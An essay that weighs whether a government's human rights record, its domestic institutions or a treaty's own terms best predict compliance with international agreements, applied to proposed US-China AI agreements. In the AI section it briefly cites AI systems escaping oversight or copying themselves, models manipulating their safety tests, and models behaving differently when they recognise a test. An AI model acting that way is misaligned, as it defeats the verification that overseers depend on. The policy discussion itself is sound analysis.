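### A torture ban and a weapons ban

A government's breach of one agreement can reveal little about whether it will keep another. Suppose that the cost of complying with an agreement changes each year and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A government complies when the cost is below the agreement's value to it. If it values a torture ban at 2 and a weapons ban at 8, it will keep the torture ban in the 20% of years when the cost is below 2, and the weapons ban in the 80% of years when the cost is below 8.

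Suppose a government's partners learn that it tortured prisoners this year. If unrelated shocks drive the two costs, the partners have learned nothing about the weapons ban, and the chance of a breach is still 20%. But if a single shock drives both, such as an uprising that makes both torture and the banned weapon more useful, the partners can infer that this year's cost is between 2 and 10. The government breaks the weapons ban only if the cost is between 8 and 10, which is a quarter of that range, so the chance of a breach rises to 25%.

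| What partners know about this year | Chance it breaks the weapons ban, unrelated costs | Chance it breaks the weapons ban, same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| It broke the torture ban | 20% | 25% |
| It kept the torture ban | 20% | 0% |

Even when both agreements face the same pressures, knowing that a state tortures raises the estimated chance that it breaches the weapons ban by only five percentage points. A weapons breach is much stronger evidence of torture, because any shock large enough to make a state breach the weapons ban also makes it breach the torture ban.

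The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is the frequency of a sign among those who break a commitment divided by its frequency among those who keep it. With a shared cost, this government tortures in every year when it breaks the weapons ban and in 75% of the years when it complies. The ratio is only 1.33, so torture is a weak warning.

If a government with a good record also valued the torture ban at 8, it would torture in only a fifth of years, and with a shared cost it would break the weapons ban in exactly those years. If such a government suddenly began to torture, that would be a much stronger warning than another year of torture in a police state.

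This view assumes that partners already know how much a government values each agreement. They have had time to learn this about most states, but not about a new state or a revolutionary government. Downs and Jones accept that a breach by a newcomer can damage its reputation on many subjects at once. Newcomers therefore have more reason to comply, and cautious partners can test them on minor agreements first. This wider damage to reputation becomes less likely as partners gather evidence about each kind of agreement. That happens quickly for trade and human rights, where governments constantly have to choose whether to comply, and slowly for defensive alliances, which are rarely invoked.

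### Sanctions as pressure

Governments sometimes punish human rights abuses by withholding cooperation on something else. Downs and Jones think the purpose is usually coercion, which would make this weak evidence that a state has a single reputation across all its agreements. States that impose trade sanctions over a human rights violation want the violator to change its behaviour. They do not expect it to default on its loans, and they might impose sanctions even where no treaty exists, as with those on South Africa in the last years of apartheid.

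They suggest that where a government cuts cooperation can show whether it has lost trust in another government or wants to put pressure on it. A government that has lost trust would cut cooperation where the next breach would hurt it most, while one applying pressure would cut cooperation where that hurts the violator most. American officials sometimes cited China's human rights record when they threatened to keep it out of the World Trade Organization, but they did not extend the threat to environmental or arms agreements. Most other states made no threats at all. If Americans had taken the record as a sign that China broke its promises generally, they would have had an obvious reason to worry about arms agreements.

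The example is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what American officials believed. A government that distrusts a partner on arms can insist on more inspections instead of keeping it out of an agreement, and outsiders might never learn that the partner's treatment of prisoners influenced that decision.

The political scientists Nielsen and Simmons checked whether states that ratified four prominent human rights treaties then received more aid, economic agreements or public praise, and found almost no evidence that they did. So other governments don't seem to treat ratification as a sign of a good partner, which is what one would expect if ratifying is easy. The study doesn't show whether governments react to torture itself.

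### How much a treaty requires

A state's record of keeping weapons treaties can also mislead, though it seems the obvious alternative to its human rights record. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point this out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, a response to the Chayeses and others who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them.

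They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The two districts' orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

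Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper treaties need harsher punishment, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperation. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The countries can sustain a 5% cut if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. They cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37% even if retaliation lasts for ever, although they discount the future by only about 5% per period.

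The cold war arms agreements fit the argument quite well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. The second agreement required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Outside arms control, most of the reduction in ozone-destroying gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required it.

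More states cheated on ambitious treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars. Japan and Italy both built cruisers about 20% bigger than they announced, and two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. Democracies and dictatorships both broke the rules, as one would expect if a treaty's terms matter more than who signs it. But some cheated more than others. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues quote, Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of its violations.

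The evidence is mixed. The treaties at the end of the cold war made deep cuts without formal penalties, including a cut of about 40% in the strategic warheads they covered. Downs and colleagues concede this but doubt the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was collapsing.

If the torture ban in the earlier calculation prohibited only methods that the police had already given up, complying might require a sacrifice of between 0 and 1 each year. The government that values the ban at 2 would then comply every year, and its perfect record would be no evidence of how it would behave under a stricter ban. Likewise, two governments' records on weapons treaties are comparable only if the treaties required similar sacrifices of them.

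### Which treaties had measurable effects

If the terms of an agreement matter most, some kinds of treaty should work much better than others. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which reported enough detail to combine. Those studies covered 53 treaties.

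The results differ sharply by subject, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. Studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child found worse human rights practices and more child labour after states joined. Studies linked GATT, a trade agreement, to less child labour and easier migration, two of the largest beneficial effects on social and civil liberties.

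The team also compared treaties outside trade and finance by whether they had mechanisms for enforcement, complaints, oversight or transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with larger effects. This is evidence against relying on openness alone to keep governments honest, since an inspector's report deters cheating only if other governments act on it.

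These findings support the view that the agreement matters, but they don't rule out a role for the party. A meta-analysis of this kind averages over all the states in each study, so it can't show whether repressive members behaved worse than others under the same terms. States may also have complied with treaties that had no measurable effect, as Austria did with the seabed treaty. Finally, governments choose which treaties get strong penalties, and may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

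### A survey of Americans and South Koreans

Researchers can test directly whether people separate one subject from another. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports survey experiments with 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in the autumn of 2016. The Americans were asked to imagine that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised in it to treat prisoners of war humanely. Some read that an independent organisation had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces, and others read that South Korea had kept its promise. All then read about a possible new treaty to protect historical artefacts in wartime, and said how likely South Korea was to keep it.

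Learning that an ally had abused prisoners lowered the Americans' estimate by 23.3 percentage points, so they trusted it much less on a related subject.

In a second stage, the violation stayed the same but the subject of the new treaty changed. The Americans rated South Korea 4.7 points more likely to keep a treaty on artefacts than one on prisoners, and another 10 points more likely to keep one on tariffs. The South Koreans, who had to guess what Americans would think, expected 5.9 points more trust on artefacts than on prisoners, but no significant further difference for tariffs. They therefore expected wider damage to their country's reputation than the Americans' answers implied.

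Guzman, whose model of a single reputation the last section described, has a reply to Downs and Jones that fits the American answers rather well. In *The limits of reputation on compliance*, Brewster (2009) quotes his comparison of a breach to a stone thrown into a lake, which makes its biggest ripples at the point of impact and smaller ones further out. If Americans would have expected equal compliance on all three subjects without the violation, then it would have lowered their expectations of South Korea's compliance by 28 points on prisoners, 23.3 on artefacts and 13.3 on tariffs. The loss would be smaller on subjects further from the violation, but still substantial.

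The supposition may be wrong, though. Only the artefact treaty had a comparison group that read about good behaviour, so the experiment can't show directly whether, or how much, the violation damaged trust on tariffs. Americans may think that countries keep tariff agreements more often than artefact treaties. When asked to explain their answers, many Americans wrote that they saw the subjects as separate, which makes this explanation less likely.

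The survey's design has other limits as evidence about human rights records. The abuse broke a promise to the United States itself, so it was closer to an arms violation than the jailing of a journalist would be. South Korea is an American ally, and people may forgive an ally more easily than a rival. The new treaties in the survey also came with independent monitors, and those for artefacts and tariffs had a history of catching violations. Trust might have fallen further without monitors. The respondents were members of the public, who may judge differently from the officials who negotiate treaties. Most importantly, the survey measured people's expectations, which could be wrong.

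### Proposals for AI agreements between rivals

People who favor an AI agreement between the United States and China, even without trust, use much the same reasoning. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the main international body in that field. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that each country will hold back only if it is confident that the other is doing the same. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses. But neither would benefit from losing control of AI systems that can copy themselves or escape oversight, and she thinks an agreement could begin there.

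Wagman proposes settling in advance which warning signs should trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models getting better at manipulating the tests used to assess them. When the signs showed danger growing faster than the safeguards, developers on both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She accepts that nobody can verify this perfectly, but thinks it would be enough to make cheating so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

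Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. She rejects the common advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, and writes that American and Soviet negotiators relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections instead of waiting for trust. She admits that a Chinese pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington. She also writes that Beijing distrusts American safety tests because they rest largely on standards that American institutions wrote for American companies' products. In her view, terms such as "responsible scaling" now also serve to protect those companies and justify export controls.

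Both writers set aside the question of which government is more honest, and neither bases the case for checks on China's human rights record. A Chinese academic has an obvious interest in an approach that makes that record irrelevant, but Wagman takes the same approach, and the demand for checks applies equally to American laboratories.

A pause would be what Downs and colleagues call a very deep agreement, because companies on both sides would otherwise keep building more powerful models. It would need a heavy penalty for cheating, and the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect much from transparency alone. Expelling a state that cheats could make matters worse. Brewster makes this point about climate treaties, where everyone benefits from wide membership and a state that leaves can pollute as it likes. An AI developer outside the agreement would be just as free to build more powerful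 models. A more plausible penalty is for the other side to resume its own work, but that would also end the pause.

Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for missiles. Dong notes that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so she wants continuous checks that both sides design. She adds that governments would still argue about where to set the limits and who supplies the test data.

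### Agreements without checks

Checks can replace trust only in agreements that include them. In the repeated game of the last section, a government that cheats profits until its partner notices. To keep the agreement, a government must put a minimum weight on the future, and with the same payoffs, a delay of twenty years would raise that minimum from 0.5 to about 0.97. If nobody ever noticed, even the most patient government would do better by cheating. A government that keeps an agreement when cheating would go unnoticed must have some other reason. It may not want the technology, or it may fear that its own officials or courts would expose a breach. Its partners have to judge the government itself to decide which reason applies.

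A state's conduct under similar agreements that were hard to check would be better evidence than its human rights record, but often nobody knows what that conduct was. Downs and Jones point out that information about compliance is very poor for many agreements, and much of it comes from states' reports on themselves. They also concede that their theory demands a lot of a state's partners, who must estimate how much the state values each agreement and which shocks affect it. Officials may not be able to make such fine distinctions.

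That uncertainty makes a human rights record somewhat useful to partners after all. The earlier calculation assumed that partners knew the government valued the weapons ban at 8. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds of government. One values the torture ban at 4 and the weapons ban at 8, and the other values them at 2 and 6. Unrelated shocks change the costs every year. Knowing only this, a partner should put the chance of a weapons breach in a given year at 30%, the average of 20% for the first kind and 40% for the second.

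A single year of torture raises the chance of a weapons breach only slightly, to 31%, because the first kind of government tortures in 60% of years and the second in 80%. After ten years of torture in a row, the government is almost certainly of the second kind, and the chance is 39%. A long human rights record can therefore help predict weapons breaches even when a single violation does not.

The result holds only if governments that place a low value on the torture ban also place a lower value on the weapons ban. If the two values are unrelated, even a century of torture would be no evidence of whether a government will keep the weapons ban. Downs and Jones give no reason to expect such a link and no data to rule one out. Only a comparison of many states' conduct on both subjects could show whether it exists.

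A state's human rights record should matter more for some technologies than for others. In this theory, a breach of one agreement helps predict a breach of another when the same shocks affect both, and Downs and Jones expect major security shocks to affect human rights agreements too. Mass protests make it more tempting to jail dissidents and to track them with facial recognition. If the government values a pledge to limit such surveillance at 2, the same as the torture ban, and keeping it is equally burdensome, a year of torture raises the chance that it breaks the pledge from 80% to 100%. Protests have little to do with whether the government keeps a promise about exporting chips or reporting an accident in an AI laboratory.

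Partners also need to know why a government broke an agreement. Brewster points out that a breach can make compliance elsewhere more likely. A newly elected Green Party might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules and keep the country's environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did. She also asks what other governments should have concluded from the American treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay under George W. Bush. If they blamed that administration's policies, a new president could restore trust fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would accept, restoring trust would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom the constitutional system gives a president in wartime, a new president would inherit the same powers, and the damage might last until the system changed or many presidents in a row had shown restraint.

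## The view that courts, legislatures and a free press make the difference

A government's own citizens, as well as other governments, can catch it breaking a promise. If a ministry secretly exports a banned chemical, or lets a favoured company train an AI model that a treaty forbids, an official who objects can in some countries tell a journalist or a member of the legislature. The legislature can then question the minister and cut off funding, a judge can order the ministry to stop, and voters can remove the government. Where the state controls the press, the judges and the opposition, an official who objects has no safe way to report the breach.

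On the third view, a bad human rights record is a warning that a state lacks courts, a legislature and a press that can hold its government to account. A government that can torture prisoners without consequences at home can probably also export chemicals in breach of its commitments without consequences, even though the torture doesn't make it want to export them. A partner would therefore do better to look at those institutions directly.

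On this view, institutions predict compliance better than a state's human rights record does. How much better depends on how often repression and weak institutions occur together. Suppose 200 states sign a ban, and 10 of the 100 with strong institutions break it, compared with 40 of the 100 with weak ones. Most repressive states have weak institutions, but some have strong ones, and some states that aren't repressive have weak ones.

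| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repressive | 10 states, 1 breaks | 70 states, 28 break | 80 states, 29 break (36%) |
| Not repressive | 90 states, 9 break | 30 states, 12 break | 120 states, 21 break (18%) |

A partner who knows only a state's human rights record will put the risk that it breaks the ban at 36% if the record is bad and 18% if it is good. A partner who knows about the state's institutions will put the risk at 40% if they are weak and 10% if they are strong, and will learn nothing more from the record. Relying on the record misleads a partner most about the 30 mild governments with weak courts, which look fairly safe but break the ban as often as the police states do.

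### Rule of law and democracy in promises about money

The political scientist Beth Simmons tested part of this idea using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict current payments. If an importer owes a foreign supplier, for example, the authorities must let the importer buy the foreign currency to pay. Members can put off this promise indefinitely but cannot take it back once made. The IMF publishes which members restrict payments but rarely punishes them, so researchers can see how governments behave when the formal penalty is weak.

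Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared countries that had made the promise, using data for 1982 to 1995. She controlled for trade deficits, swings in export and import prices, world interest rates and the number of neighbours breaking the same promise. She measured the rule of law on a six-point scale that a risk-analysis firm produces for investors. It covers the strength of the courts, the orderly transfer of power and people's willingness to settle disputes by law. An increase from 2.3 to 5.7 on this scale (from one standard deviation below the average to one above it) lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 45 percentage points.

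Simmons estimated that democracy had almost no effect. She scored it from 0 to 10 by how openly people compete for office and how far institutions limit the chief executive. The correlation between the two measures is only 0.27. In earlier work on countries that had joined the IMF by 1980, she found that democracies complied somewhat less.

Some individual records are surprising. The 38 members that Simmons lists as having no violations up to 1997 include Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States. The United Kingdom restricted payments every year from 1967 to 1971. But Russia had only just made the promise, and oil exporters with plenty of foreign currency gave up little by keeping it. Simmons also counted every restriction as a violation without checking whether the IMF had temporarily approved it.

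Her results support the third view only in part. She found that governments with competent bureaucracies broke the promise more often, probably because rationing foreign currency takes skilled officials. She also attributes compliance more to investors than to judges. In her account, a government known for protecting property would lose a valuable reputation by breaking an international rule, while one that ignores property rights has little to lose. This is close to Guzman's idea of a single reputation, at least among investors. The firm's analysts may also have marked a country down partly because it blocked payments, which would make the link between property protection and compliance look stronger than it is.

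The scale doesn't measure press freedom or opposition either. One party has governed Singapore since independence and the press there has little freedom, yet the country broke the promise in only one year. Simmons also didn't include a human rights score, so her study can't show whether a state's record helps predict compliance once the quality of its courts is known.

### Whether signing changes what a government does

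Simmons also estimated that, with economic conditions held equal, the probability of restrictions was 69% for countries that had made the promise and 87% for countries that had not. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its last restrictions. After five years it was about 2 points.

Jana von Stein, another political scientist, thought that much of this was a selection effect, because governments were already behaving like signatories before they signed. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used Simmons's data on up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of their years, and non-signatories in 76%. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before they signed. IMF officials usually urged a government to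 sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

To separate the treaty from the reasons for joining it, von Stein gave each state two hidden inclinations, one to sign and one to restrict payments:

z = wγ + μ (the state signs if z is above zero)

y = xβ + ε (the state restricts payments if y is above zero)

The terms wγ and xβ contain what researchers can measure, such as trade and growth. The terms μ and ε contain everything else, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. If that belief makes a state more willing to sign and less willing to restrict payments, μ and ε are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression counts the belief's effect as the treaty's. Von Stein estimated the restriction equation separately for signatories and other states. The correlation was −0.53 among signatories, and negative but not statistically significant among the others.

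She concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the treaty's apparent effect, depending on how long ago a country had last restricted payments. The remaining effect was a 13-point reduction in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost nothing after that. In her view, the treaty works mainly as a screen, because joining takes enough political effort to keep out governments that don't expect to comply.

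Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that governments don't sign at random, but argued that a treaty can both screen its members and restrain them when they are later tempted to break it. A government that brings its policy into line before signing may also do so because of the treaty.

Simmons and Hopkins raised serious technical objections. Von Stein included a variable marking the years after signature, which by construction predicts perfectly that a state has signed. With such a variable the model has no proper solution, and it gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999%. They also showed that she had changed several things at once. When they kept her model but assumed no hidden selection, the estimated effect in the year after a restriction was 13.7 points, compared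 with 9.8 with selection. Most of the gap between her estimates and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

They then matched countries instead. For each of 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, they looked for a similar period in which a country did not sign. Both countries had to have restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. They also balanced the groups on signs of a government's commitment to open markets, including GATT membership. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 periods.

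| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controlled for measured conditions | Up to 27 points, two years after the last restriction |
| Von Stein | Modelled unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched similar countries | 17.7 points in the year of signing, 24.2 in the next |

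The plausible range for the matched estimates runs from about 4 to 43 points for the year after signing, and includes zero for the year of signing. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences, which was von Stein's original objection. The evidence suggests some restraining effect in the first year or two, but its size is uncertain.

The disagreement matters most when a government changes. If a treaty only screens out states that are unlikely to comply, a reforming minister's signature is little guide to what a successor will do. A treaty can only screen if joining it is hard. Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration did not have to make their AI companies meet any requirement before signing, so we can infer less from their signatures than from an Article VIII commitment.

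### Whether democracies are more reliable allies

Military alliances put promises under much more strain than currency rules do, and alliances between democracies tend to last longer than others. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined whether states honoured their alliance commitments when war came. She used data on exactly what each alliance required, covering wars between 1816 and 1944, so a state that stayed out of a war its treaty didn't cover did not count as breaking its word. States kept their commitments about 75% of the time. Non-democracies broke them more often than democracies, and major powers more often than other states. Violations were also more common when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed.

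Leeds's explanation is that democratic leaders find it harder to reverse a public commitment and face greater consequences at home if they do. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2004) argue that democratic politics can also make commitments less reliable, because majorities shift and the voters who bear the burden of a war may not be the ones who wanted the alliance. They point out that a long-lived alliance may simply be untested, and that democracies would need formal treaties less if their word were unusually credible. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to the aid of allies that were fighting.

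The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Checking every treaty's terms, as Leeds did, is the better way to find broken promises, because a state may have several allies and owe military help to only some of them. But her result may still reflect the kind of country that becomes a democracy. Gibler and Nieman's model in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* treats the cases as a mixture of two populations and estimates the process of state development alongside reliability. In that model, democracies were no more reliable than other allies. Alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable, whoever signed them.

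Alliances are also an imperfect guide to technology commitments, because allies usually promise to act, while parties to a technology agreement usually promise to hold back. A legislature that is slow to approve a war makes an alliance promise harder to keep. The same slowness could help a state keep a technology agreement, since a government that wanted to start a forbidden programme would have to get funding approved despite opposition in the legislature.

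### Governments that leave agreements openly

The main objection to the third view is that elections replace the people who made the promise. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran, which has a much worse human rights record than the United States, had by then kept its side of the deal for over two years. It began to exceed the limits in 2019.

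American institutions did little to prevent this. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his administration described it as a set of political commitments, so a court had no American law to enforce. Ratification might not have helped. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. President George W. Bush left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after giving the six months' notice it required.

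Leaving a treaty with notice under its own terms is lawful, unlike breaking it in secret. The American exit from the Iran deal falls somewhere between the two. The United States left openly, but lawyers disagree about whether it did so lawfully, because the deal had no exit clause and the UN Security Council had endorsed it. In the repeated game, a government whose partner leaves openly gets P each year from then on, because both can now do as they like. If the partner cheats in secret, the government gets S, the worst payoff, every year until it finds out. Courts and a free press make secret cheating less likely, but they do much less to prevent open exits.

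Open withdrawal from an agreement can still be very damaging. If each new presidential term brings a one in five chance that the government abandons an agreement, the agreement has only about a one in three chance of surviving five terms. Notice helps less when the other side has dismantled something it can't quickly rebuild. A partner of the United States therefore has to plan for a change of policy, with long notice periods and concessions it can reverse, even if it has little fear that the United States will cheat secretly. The Article VIII studies can't show how large this problem is, because governments cannot withdraw from that commitment.

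### Regulators and provinces in China

China has many rules on AI and several agencies to enforce them, mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Both work under the direction of the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce the rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities. China set up a separate electricity regulator in the early 2000s. The regulator never had much power over ministries and state companies, and the government merged it into another agency in 2013.

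A regulator that depends on political leaders can still act forcefully. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. But such a regulator may be unable to refuse when the leadership wants leniency. If China signed a treaty limiting AI training, its regulator might first accept a late report from a favoured company, then a weak safety test, and eventually a forbidden model. No Chinese court or opposition party would be able to object.

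China's civil nuclear regulators also work inside the Party-led state, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check some of the plants alongside them, which partly makes up for the lack of an independent regulator. This is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because China has little to gain by cheating at those plants. It is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it is allowed to have bombs, and it chooses which civil plants to offer for inspection. A company close to building the world's most powerful AI model might gain a great deal by cheating.

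The Chinese central government's ability to keep its commitments also depends on provincial officials, who are promoted largely for delivering economic growth. Under the 2013 national air pollution plan, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed after the central government sent inspection teams. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, sees a longer pattern of provinces sacrificing safety to meet Beijing's other demands. During the zero-Covid policy, for example, he says officials widely ignored basic safety rules.

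Colville expects the same with AI, because the central government wants 70% of the economy and society to be using it within two years. His main example is Hello Auto, a self-driving company that announced plans in June 2025 for 70,000 vehicles by 2027. Later that year one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, and an industry insider said the company could not have gathered enough road data in six months. The accident is weak evidence about provincial government, because Colville doesn't show that officials waived any rule for the company. Chinese news outlets reported the accident and found an earlier collision, so the press in China can expose a company's failures, though exposing a decision by the central leadership is far more dangerous.

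The pollution case suggests that Beijing can make provinces keep a promise without free elections or independent courts, provided it wants the promise kept. Colville doubts that it will want safety promises kept when they conflict with national strategy. He points to open-source models, which anyone can download and misuse. Chinese companies and industry associations know the risk, but the government has treated open-source development as a route to scientific progress since 2021, and Xi Jinping has promised other countries more of it. Central inspectors would not help then, because they would be working for the government that had given safety a lower priority.

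## Whether human rights treaties change what governments do

Most governments monitor their own compliance with human rights treaties, so they keep these promises only for as long as they want to. A state that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs, but a state that tortures its prisoners does no direct harm to other states, so they have little reason to police it. If repressive states nevertheless treated people better after ratifying, their signatures would be worth something even on pledges that nobody can easily enforce.

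### Members that score worse than expected

Hathaway looked at genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's seats in parliament. To measure torture, her researchers graded the State Department's yearly reports for 1985 to 1998 from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant). Before any adjustment, members of the UN Convention Against Torture averaged 2.70, almost the same as the 2.76 for non-members. Members of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on free speech, fair trials and similar rights, did better than non-members on a seven-point scale of civil liberty where 1 is best, averaging 3.77 compared with 4.66.

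Rich and peaceful democracies tend to treat people well whether or not they ratify treaties. So Hathaway adjusted for war, population, income, democracy, trade, foreign aid and each state's rating in the previous year. In most of the tests she also gave each country its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Sudan. She counted the years since ratification because she expected any effect to build up slowly.

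In Hathaway's ten tests of worldwide treaties and their optional provisions, ratification was never associated with significantly better ratings. It was associated with significantly worse ratings twice, for the Genocide Convention and the torture convention. Both results are fragile, since the genocide result disappeared when she removed the country baselines and the torture result disappeared when she added them. This is poor evidence that treaties do harm, and Hathaway says only that it would be premature to rule that out. The tests also don't support the claim that ratification improves behaviour.

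Full democracies, with a score of 10 out of 10, were a partial exception. Those that joined the Convention on the Political Rights of Women had more women in parliament than expected, and those that let individuals complain under the civil rights covenant had better civil liberties. Democracies scoring 8 or more also did better on genocide if they had ratified that convention. But full democracies that joined the torture convention did worse on torture than expected, though none ever had a torture score above 3.

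Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty also declares a position. If other governments reward a government for that position and nobody checks what it does, it can carry on as before, with less pressure to change. She contrasts this with the IMF's Article VIII, where breaches are easy to see.

### The worst abusers over fifteen years

Hathaway's averages include states like Denmark, but the treaties exist mainly for repressive states like Iraq. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) counted how many of the six main UN human rights treaties each of 153 states had ratified between 1976 and 1999. States that had ratified more of them treated people worse, even after adjusting for the previous year's human rights score, income, trade, population and democracy. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

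They called this the paradox of empty promises. Ratifying a treaty can make a government look respectable and harder to criticise. But the treaty also gives campaigners a standard to quote, and states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations behaved better.

The evidence that treaties did harm was weaker than the evidence for the other half of the paradox. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui gave every year its own baseline, the estimated harm from each extra treaty fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. They had to leave the previous year's score out of the same test, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. The smaller estimate is still a reason for caution, because ratifications accumulated over time, and anything else that worsened scores over the same years would look like an effect of the treaties.

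Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, tested whether repressive governments simply need more time. Building courts, training police and changing attitudes might take a decade, and progress might be too uneven to detect with a measure that assumes steady change each year. They took states at level 3 or higher on a five-level scale of repression when they ratified, and looked for an effect of the torture convention and the civil rights covenant in each year from one to fifteen years after ratification. They found no significant effect in any of those years.

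Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated that states at the very worst level had about a 50% chance of any improvement, even from 5 to 4, whether or not they had ratified. Some improvement would be expected without a treaty, because a state at the bottom of the scale can only stay there or rise, and some of the worst years are war years. The estimates are too rough to rule out a modest effect in either direction, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui accept that treaties may have stopped some states from getting worse.

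Across all states, ratifying the civil rights covenant was associated with better behaviour where there was more democracy or a stronger civil society. Among states that were already repressive when they ratified, both patterns were weaker, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. A fifth of these repressive states were democracies, so elections alone did not make already abusive governments keep this promise. This counts somewhat against the view that institutions make the difference, though elections are only one of those institutions.

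### Comparing states that were equally likely to join

All these comparisons are open to the selection effect, because governments choose whether to ratify.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) reached a much more hopeful conclusion. She thinks treaties work through a country's own politics. Ratification can put a subject on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers a text to cite in lawsuits and give campaigners a promise to quote. People in a stable democracy already have most of these tools, and in a stable autocracy using them is too dangerous. So she expected the largest gains in the many countries in between, and found them there, in civil rights, women's rights, children's rights and protection from torture.

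To deal with selection, Simmons used instrumental variables. This method uses only the variation in ratification produced by a factor that has no other connection with how a government treats people. One of her factors was legal tradition, since governments in common-law countries tend to be more cautious about treaties that their judges might interpret broadly. The method fails if the factor also affects behaviour directly, and a common-law tradition might well do so, for example by making it easier for judges to free people whom the police are holding unlawfully.

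*Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (Hill 2010) compares states that ratified a treaty with similar states that did not, much as Simmons and Hopkins did for the IMF commitment. Ratifying the torture convention or the civil rights covenant was still associated with worse practices, while ratifying the convention on discrimination against women was associated with better ones.

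Matching misses a government's attitude to treaties, which is not in any standard dataset. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu found a way to estimate it. He writes in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* that states reveal which kinds of treaty they like through their whole history of joining and refusing, just as members of Congress reveal their politics through their votes. He therefore took the algorithm that researchers use to place members of Congress on a scale and applied it to treaties to estimate how likely each state was to join each one.

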